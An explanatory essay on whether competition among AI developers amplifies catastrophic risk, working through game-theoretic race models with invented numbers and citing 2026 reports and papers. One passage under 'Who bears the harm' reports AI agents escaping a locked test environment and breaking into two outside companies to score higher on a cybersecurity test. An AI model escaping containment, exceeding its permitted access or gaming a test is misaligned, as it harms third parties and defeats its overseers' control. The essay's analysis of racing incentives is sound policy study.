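# Competition between AI developers: does it amplify harm or limit it?

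## What are AI developers competing for, and what would make the competition "runaway"?

AI developers are companies that train advanced AI models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and software agents that can write programs and do research largely by themselves. The handful of companies that lead the field bid for the same chips, hire from the same small pool of researchers and sell to many of the same customers, and each wants the strongest model. People who follow the industry disagree about how this rivalry affects safety. Some think it pushes every developer into dangers that none would choose alone. Others think that market competition mostly corrects itself, and that lasting harm comes when firms win protection from the state. The two sides disagree partly because the word "competition" covers several activities with quite different consequences.

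### The developers and what they want

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, compares five developers by the computing power they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million, and SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that DeepMind may have been ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI chips, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not too far behind in quality. China's DeepSeek makes such models.

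AI developers compete most openly for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the market for compute was "intensely competitive", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Yet some of its competitors also supply it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, have invested in it and buy its models, and SpaceXAI has agreed to rent it an entire data centre. A firm that cared only about beating its rivals would be unlikely to do that, so at least sometimes a developer values the rent more than its position relative to rivals.

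Compute costs money, so developers compete for capital too. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026, ahead of OpenAI, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) predicts that the first firm to reach public investors will gain an immediate advantage in chips, data centres and staff. Developers already compete hard for staff. According to Epoch AI, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made top researchers enormous pay offers and delivered soup to them by hand. Developers also compete for customers, who provide information as well as revenue. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* explains that real use of its products shows where people find value and where they get stuck, which helps to shape its research.

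Developers must divide their compute between serving customers, capability research (making models more powerful) and safety research (looking for ways to keep models under control and hard to misuse). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, and that research had the larger share the year before. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on training models and $2.7 billion on running them for customers. Neither estimate separates safety research from capability research, which would be the most useful split. The distinction between training models and running them is also becoming less clear. Muppidi, a reporter, heard the head of OpenAI's data-centre team tell an audience to "stop talking about training versus inference" (inference means running a finished model), because the company's models now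 train more or less constantly.

The trade-off is strict only when the supply of chips is fixed. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* argues that growth funds research, infrastructure and safety together. That may well be true, but managers still have to decide how much of the larger total goes to safety, and they take their rivals into account when they do.

### Bidding, selling and ranking

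When developers bid up the price of inputs, they pay the higher price themselves, which gives them a reason to buy less. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

Winning customers works differently because a firm has to offer something people will pay for, and several developers can grow at once by doing this. Customers also keep some power over developers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic has made huge compute commitments while its customers can leave whenever they like.

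A contest is rivalry in which the reward depends on rank, so one firm's gain in position is another's loss. An example on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes scientists who each spend more time on grant applications to beat the others. The pot of money stays the same size, so they all lose time and win no more money in total. Any scientist who opted out would soon be replaced by one who hadn't.

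How much of the rivalry between AI developers is a contest of this kind depends largely on first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share that goes to whoever arrives first. The first café beside a new railway station has this advantage because commuters form their habits before a second café opens. For AI developers, it would matter most to be first to build models much stronger than today's, especially models that can do AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this to be the company's core plan and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

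Leads have so far been short. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceXAI in June 2026 but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects whatever the best models can do to be widely available in less than a year, in models that run on a personal computer. Short leads seem to reduce the reward for being first, and with it the reason to take risks. They also seem to increase the penalty for stopping because, as Epoch AI argues, a firm that stands still soon has nothing special to sell, so it must keep building better models or excel at some other service. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks a more basic question of people who talk of a race between America and China, which is what capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, and how long it lasts. The same question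 applies to companies.

A developer that trains a stronger model can, with that one decision, bid for chips, please its customers and push a rival down the rankings. Whether the competition becomes runaway depends on how much of the developer's benefit comes from its rank.

### When competition would run away

A race to the bottom is an equilibrium in which every firm takes less care than they would all choose if they decided together. In economics, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone, and it can be bad for everyone in it. For example, when the front row at a seated concert stands up to see better, the row behind has to stand to see at all, and soon the whole hall is standing. The view is no better than before, but no one gains by sitting down alone.

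An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on other people. For example, a household that burns damp wood saves money on fuel, but its smoke gets into the neighbours' washing.

Competition between developers would be "runaway" if each firm's speed raised its rivals' speed and no cost that the firms pay themselves stopped the process. Suppose, as a toy example, that one developer speeds up its research by 10 points and that each firm answers the other's latest step with a step half as large. The rival adds 5, the first firm adds 2.5, and so on, until their combined increase levels off at 20 points. If each firm instead matches the other's step in full, both keep accelerating until something stops them. Costs that the firms pay themselves, such as the price of chips, may do so, in which case the contest is wasteful but limits itself. If the growing harm falls on others,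 as an externality, the firms can go on long after the total harm exceeds the total benefit.

People also use "runaway" to describe an "intelligence explosion", a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compares a coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. This could happen inside a single company with no rivals, but rivalry makes it harder for a company to stop. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a milder loop, in which compute improves the models, better models bring in revenue, and the revenue buys more compute. This loop would end if customers stopped paying.

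### Who bears the harm

Whether a firm's own financial losses can restrain it depends on who gets hurt. For questions about competition, it is therefore more useful to sort harms by who bears the loss than by severity. Grey and Segerie (2025) sort them by severity in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review of the dangers of AI. Their categories range from harms to particular people or places, to catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of humanity or more but allow recovery, to existential harms from which humanity never recovers.

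Some harms fall on the customer. If a model gives a business the wrong figures or deletes its files, the business can complain, demand its money back or switch to a rival, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent such failures.

Other harms fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A criminal who uses a model to help write malicious software also hurts people who never bought the model. These harms are externalities unless a court, a regulator or public anger makes the developer bear the consequences.

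A large enough catastrophe would destroy the firms as well. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer has a selfish reason to be careful here, since it would lose everything, but its own loss would be a tiny part of the total. Afterwards there might be no customers to take their business elsewhere and no court to sue in, and, as Grey and Segerie observe, nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe.

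### How the worry about a race arose

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes situations that everyone in them hates and no one can leave. It gives more than a dozen examples, including fish farmers who pollute the lake they share because no single farmer gains by buying a filter. In each case, people competing for one thing get a chance to gain an edge by sacrificing something else of value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest follow or drop out. Soon everyone is back in the same relative position but has lost what they sacrificed.

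Alexander also asked why the world is not much worse than it is, and named four restraints: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that firms and politicians compete partly by giving people what they want. Alexander feared that technology would weaken these restraints, most obviously physical limits. In *Superintelligence*, which Alexander was reading that month, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that rival projects to build a superhuman machine intelligence would skimp on precautions to finish first. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that the outlook is much less bleak if they are only 95% selfish.

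The worry reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that cites Bostrom's book. Its signers described an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". They asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but the developers did not pause.

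By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). This is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but it doesn't establish how much less careful the pressure has made them.

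### The two claims

Those who think the race amplifies harm argue that a developer that slows down alone loses its place and prevents very little, because the others carry on. According to Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, once one party commits to racing, the rest feel they must keep going. The race can then end in only four ways: an agreement or an outside force halts it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's capacity to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. Grey and Segerie call competitive pressure a "risk amplifier" because a firm in a hurry may release a system before testing it properly, which makes every other kind of harm more likely. The argument does not assume that developers have bad intentions. Amodei runs a leading developer even though, Nolan reports, he has put the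 chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) explains this choice by arguing that not building AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

The opposing argument is that market pressures restrain developers from rushing. A developer that rushes has to buy scarce chips at rising prices, using revenue from customers who can leave or money from investors who can refuse. Rivals soon catch up with any lead it gains, so a sensible firm will not risk its survival for one. Safety can also attract buyers; Amodei writes of a "race to the top", in which developers compete on it. On this view, the checks fail mainly when the state removes them, for instance with a subsidy, a shield against lawsuits or a licence that newcomers cannot get. The danger to watch for is then regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms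 they are meant to restrain. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of this for supporting regulation. Concern about a race is also compatible with concern about capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting Amodei, whose company is winning the race, set the pace for everyone.

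## How can a race make every developer accept more danger than it wants?

An example with invented numbers shows how two sensible developers can end up taking a risk that neither likes, and what would stop them.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can go carefully or fast. If both go at the same speed, they have equal odds of winning. If only one goes fast, it has an 80% chance of winning. A catastrophe would destroy the prize, and the probability of one is 5% if both are careful, 12% if only one goes fast and 20% if both do.

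Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and the prize survives 95% of the time, so each gets 47.5 on average. If only one goes fast, it has an 80% chance of winning, but the prize survives 88% of the time. The fast developer then averages 70.4 and its careful rival 17.6. If both go fast, the prize survives 80% of the time and each averages 40.

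| A developer's expected payoff | Its rival is careful | Its rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 47.5 | 17.6 |
| It goes fast | 70.4 | 40 |

Each developer does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, a developer gets 70.4 by going fast and 47.5 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, it gets 40 by going fast and 17.6 by being careful. Both therefore go fast, and each ends up with 40 instead of the 47.5 it would get if both were careful, at four times the risk of catastrophe. Either would sign an agreement that bound both to be careful, but neither gains by being careful alone.

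Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines one as a game in which defecting is the dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the other player does), even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Whether the race in the example fits this definition depends on the probability of catastrophe when both developers go fast. If it were 65% instead of 20%, each would expect 17.5, slightly less than the 17.6 it could get by being careful while its rival rushed. Above about 65%, going fast is no longer the best reply to a fast rival. One developer then goes fast and the other holds back, though each would prefer to be the fast one. So fear of catastrophe can restrain even a selfish developer, but in this example only when the risk is enormous.

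The table leaves out losses to outsiders. If a catastrophe also caused the public a loss of 1,000, the public's expected loss would rise from 50 when both developers are careful to 200 when both go fast, while the developers' own combined loss from racing is only 15. The developers would still make the same choices, because the public's loss doesn't change any figure in the table. An agreement between them would lower the risk to 5%, which suits them but may still be far more than the public would accept.

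### How much a little speed buys

The political scientist Allan Dafoe defines competitive pressure as how steeply a contestant's probability of winning rises with its investment in winning, while the others' investment stays the same. The probability doesn't rise in a lottery, or for a contestant so far ahead or behind that extra effort changes nothing. It can rise steeply when the contestants are nearly even.

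In the example, speeding up adds 30 percentage points to a developer's odds. Suppose instead that a lone fast developer won only 53% of the time, with the same risks of catastrophe as before. Against a careful rival, going fast would yield 46.6 and being careful 47.5. Against a fast rival, going fast would yield 40 and being careful 41.4. Both developers would therefore be careful without any agreement. Short leads may be less reassuring than they look, because a little extra speed can change who is first when developers are close.

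Dafoe adds that a contest can push people into taking too much risk even when the danger falls only on themselves, because whatever raises one contestant's odds of winning lowers another's. The problem is worse when the danger also falls on outsiders.

A developer's willingness to trade safety for speed also depends on how much it expects to lose if a rival wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* gives a rule for when a developer gains by moving resources from safety to speed. It gains if the proportional fall in the chance that its AI is safe, divided by the proportional rise in its odds of winning, is smaller than the fraction of value it expects to lose if its rival wins. If it expects to lose a fifth of that value, making its AI 1% less likely to be safe benefits it only if its odds of winning rise by more than 5%. If it expects to lose everything, a rise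 of just over 1% is enough.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turned these ideas into a model that much later work has used. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that all goes well, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

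A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability determines how much skill matters. A team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution, which is decisive if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and nearly irrelevant if they range from 0 to 10.

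Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly wins slightly more often, and the greater its enmity, the more it values this gain. But it also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams, those cases are rarer, so cutting safety adds less risk. Teams stop cutting when the added risk offsets the gain. This happens at a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, capped at 1. With a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth.

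Information changes the result, usually for the worse. For a maximum capability of 2 and full enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its lead over the second team determines how careful it can be without being overtaken. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. The second team could then overtake it only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it doesn't try. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to take fewer precautions and pass it. A narrow lead is therefore very dangerous in this model.

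More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weak teams take risks, and if skill matters enough, more teams make a weak one less likely to win.

The original model's finding about information depends on the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead wins for certain. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes this assumption by adding luck, so that a small lead only improves the odds. Public information then makes rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but take less care over safety if they discover that they are close. Emery and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. Real research involves a good deal of luck, so the original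 result is weak grounds for keeping developers ignorant of one another's progress. They also let the losers' systems cause disasters, and found that the race became more dangerous the more the overall risk depended on the losers.

Sharing the prize reduces the danger in the original model. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), each team promises to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad for teams that value those causes. If all the teams value them as much as their own success, a promise to donate half the prize halves their effective enmity, and the leader that was 0.3 points ahead doubles its safety level to 0.6.

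### Gan's model of a race between three developers

Models like these indicate what makes a race more dangerous but not by how much. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the size of these effects. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

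Each developer doubles its compute every six months. It puts 5% of its compute into safety research and a fixed share of its choosing into capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, but better models also make research more productive. With a 50% share for capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress happens in the last three.

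Danger is measured as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% probability of catastrophe. Part of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the later hazard at each level of capability by about 64%. If developers slow down, they know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months exposed to danger at that level. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month". When all three developers race, it is 8.3%, a reduction of 0.083 in the cumulative hazard.

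Two forces stop a developer from taking that month. The first is the contest for commercial leadership, a prize worth half of the industry's value. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. The second is the "hazard externality". A catastrophe at any one developer would wipe out all three, but each counts only the threat to its own stake, which is a third of the threat its speed poses to the industry.

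Gan combines these forces into a hurdle, the smallest reduction in danger from a month's delay for which a developer will accept more delay. If the three developers decide together, a month's delay costs them only the usual 0.25% for waiting for money, because their relative positions don't change. A developer that decides alone also gives up odds of winning worth 2.5%, bringing the total to 2.75%. Because it counts only a third of the reduction in danger, the reduction must be three times that total to persuade it, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle the developers would use together. The formula for the racing hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value.

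The next table compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three developers. It also shows the race with each force removed in turn. The length of the takeoff period without the externality follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
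| Contest without the externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Externality without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule thus lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of that gap due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every private benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning. The 91% therefore does not mean that the externality hardly matters.

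One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement under the common rule. This supports the complaint that slowing down alone is mostly futile, though a fall of 18 points still matters.

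More safety research also reduces the risk less than one might expect. If every developer has to put 25% of its compute into safety research, racing developers raise their capability research to 75% by taking compute from their customers. The risk falls only to 54%, while a common rule with the same safety share would bring it to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit speed.

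Open source could, in principle, end the contest. If every developer immediately published each discovery about capabilities, none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also push all three forward together, so each would take into account all the danger it added. The three would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. Actual open releases are far from this ideal. They come late, which gives the publisher a head start, and developers keep some research private. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings too.

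### What Gan's numbers rest on

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, so they are not evidence that racing is dangerous. Gan took them from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offers them "for the sake of example" and says that its members are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. The three companies come from the same example, as does a 40% risk under a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan used the 40% figure to set how effective safety work is in the model, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect as that system.

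Gan also did not measure how strongly developers respond to the contest. He set the strength of that response so that racing developers would put exactly 50% of their compute into capability research. In effect, the contest accounts for whatever speed the rest of the model leaves unexplained. If the contest were half as decisive, the three developers would use 8% of their compute for capability research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as decisive, they would use all the compute left over from safety research, and the risk would be 81%.

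The results are also sensitive to how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. If the probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share of the gap falls to 69% if one removes it first, 20% if one removes it second, and 44% on average. Below about 11.8%, the calibration fails because impatience and the externality alone push developers past a 50% research share, so no strength of contest makes them choose it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give medians of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe, which are below that threshold. He replies, reasonably, that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the risk overall. Still, someone who accepts the survey figures for a full-speed takeoff can't use his estimate of the contest's importance.

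The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger then falls in fewer months, so a developer avoids more exposure by speeding up. But if the contest keeps its original strength, developers race even harder, at the 95% limit.

Even where the model works, the common rule is extreme. Developers would keep buying chips for almost six years, until they had nearly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, and would use almost all of it to serve customers. If they could agree to delay by at most 12 months, the best common rule would reduce the risk only to 47%. The rule also maximises the developers' joint payoff, which leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and its benefits from earlier AI.

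In Gan's model, developers also cannot change their research share as the danger grows. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at every moment. When the firms are level with each other, both pause while their models are only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but both race once their models are well beyond it.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

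In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches the bleaker conclusion that in a certain kind of race, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether the players rush. David Tan, who works in finance, first posted the paper in December 2025. The players are two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any human cognitive task.

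If the leader's AI is safe, the leader gets the whole prize and the follower gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer the same catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth 25, deployment costs the leader 10, the AI is safe with probability 80%, and each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The leader expects 20 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for deployment, for a net loss of 10. The follower expects to lose 20, so leading is better even though it loses money on average. If each side would instead lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the expected losses would be 190 and 200. Leading would still be better by 10, because the risk of catastrophe adds the same amount to both sides' expected losses.

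Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this range, the prize is large enough to make leading better than following, but too small to make deployment worthwhile. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If the loss is 1,000, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which both sides rush to deploy, even though each expects to regret it.

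The term cancels because Tan assumes that waiting cannot lower the risk. A player that waits becomes the follower, and the rival deploys at the same moment with an AI that is exactly as likely to fail. The risk therefore gives neither player a reason to wait. Sharing the catastrophe is not enough to cancel the term, since Gan's developers share it too and it restrains them. In the two-developer example, by contrast, a developer that chose care over speed against a fast rival lowered the risk from 20% to 12%. Holding back also helps in Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to strike first.

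Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already started, so each side must take its rival's acceleration for granted. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which the players choose whether to race at all and mutual restraint can be stable if the catastrophe is bad enough. He also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed the rival was far from deploying, the leader could go back to weighing the danger against the benefits. The assumption seems to fit the moment when two developers have equally risky systems ready and each is sure that the other is about to release. It fits the years before that badly, because a developer still decides how much to test and how fast to train, and those decisions change the risk.

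If the two sides differ in safety, the possible catastrophe affects their decisions again, but it may not restrain them. Suppose a player believes that its own AI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, this difference adds 10 to the advantage of going first, and a worse catastrophe adds more. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Two developers can both reason this way, although at least one of them must be wrong to think it is the safer one.

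Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states whose choices do change the risk. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins after pausing has none. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas imply that pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races. Between these two thresholds, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to secure victory.

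The two-developer example works the same way if each developer loses something beyond the prize in a catastrophe. With an extra loss of 400 each, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A company itself cannot lose that much, because bankruptcy limits its loss to what it has. The people who run it can, because they and their families would live through the catastrophe or die in it. How much this restrains them depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they believe their own restraint would make it less likely.

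## Does more competition always mean more danger?

In most markets, an extra competitor benefits the public by lowering prices and giving customers another option. An extra AI developer may do the same, but it may also change how careful the others are. Three economic models from 2026 give different results. In one, more firms make the race more dangerous. In another, a rival can make a firm either rush or wait. In the third, two firms that fear the same disaster can restrain each other without government help.

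### Dividing one pool among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's odds of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

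A toy version with invented rules shows why. Suppose a firm's probability of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed, and the probability that its AGI is safe is the share of its own budget that it spends on safety. Losers get nothing. A firm with one equal rival accounts for half of the industry's spending on speed, so spending 10% more raises its probability of winning by only about 5% (from 50% to 52.4%). A firm with four equal rivals gains about 8% from the same increase (from 20% to 21.6%). Firms therefore spend more on speed when they have more rivals. Two firms each spend a third of their budgets on it, five firms spend 44% and ten firms 47%. In this version, most of the damage comes from the first few rivals. In Gan's formula, by contrast, each extra developer raises the hurdle for slowing down by the same amount.

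Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. In smaller markets, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain, but in larger ones AGI is so dangerous that even the winner expects to lose. Firms keep racing anyway. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, while every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the winner expects to gain 20. If crowding raises the risk to 30%, the winner expects to lose 20, but a firm that lets someone else win expects to lose 90. Each firm would therefore still rather win, even though all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

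These firms end up in a race that none of them should want, even though they can lower the risk by spending more on safety. This resembles the "suicide region" in Tan's model of two states, except that Tan's players cannot lower the risk by waiting.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical size, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number is above it. A plausible reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI has something to protect, so it spends a good part of any extra money on safety. A firm racing mainly to avoid being beaten has less reason to do so. Limiting chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

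A firm can also slow its rivals down by convincing them that it has committed to going slowly itself. A public project that put safety first would have a similar effect. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that a firm may ask for industry-wide rules simply because it wants relief from competitive pressure. So a developer's support for regulation is weak evidence of either public spirit or a wish to shut out newcomers.

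A fixed pool of resources is a fair assumption for advanced chips in any one year, when one developer's order delays another's. The assumption is weaker for capital, since a new developer may attract investors who would never have backed the existing ones. Below the critical size, splitting a pool seems to do harm by giving each firm more rivals and a smaller budget to spend on safety. A newcomer that brings its own money adds a rival but doesn't shrink the other firms' budgets.

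### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the decision to release a product rather than the research before it. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. If a firm releases its product at once, everyone soon learns whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. The firm can instead test the product privately and decide later whether to release it. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival has a first-mover advantage and keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

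Suppose the whole market yields a profit of 10 in each period if the product is safe, an unsafe product costs the industry 10 in damages, and each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. Suppose also that the two products share the same flaws, so that both are safe or neither is, and that testing is perfect. Early release then loses 1 on average in the first period (a gain of 4.5 minus a loss of 5.5), and the firms learn nothing from it that they could not have learned by testing, so if they decided together, both would wait.

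A firm that decides alone also thinks about its market share. With a 45% probability both products are safe, and the firm that went first then keeps, say, 80% of a market worth 10 instead of half of it. That is worth 1.35 on average, more than the loss of 1. Each firm therefore releases early whatever the other does, and each averages 1.75 instead of the 2.25 it would have had if both had waited. The outcome changes if the advantage is smaller:

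| Share of the market that a lone first mover keeps | Expected gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.35 | Both release early |
| 70% | 0.90 | Both release early, or both wait |
| 60% | 0.45 | Both wait |

In the middle row, fear of missing out determines whether the firms release. A firm that released alone would bear the whole loss of 1 for a gain of 0.90, so it waits if it expects its rival to wait. But if it expects its rival to release, joining in brings a loss of only 0.5, because the two would split the market and the damages, and it avoids falling behind. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release, and both firms prefer the first. A rumour that the other side is about to release could be enough to make both release. Choi and colleagues find that this fear greatly widens the range of conditions in which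 firms rush.

They also find that firms are more likely to rush if their products are alike. A head start helps a firm only if its rival's product also turns out to be safe, since otherwise the firm would have had the market to itself anyway. If the flaws in the example were independent, both products would be safe only about 20% of the time. The gain from going first with an 80% share would then fall from 1.35 to 0.61, and the firms would rush only for fear of being left behind. This matters for AI because developers use very similar methods.

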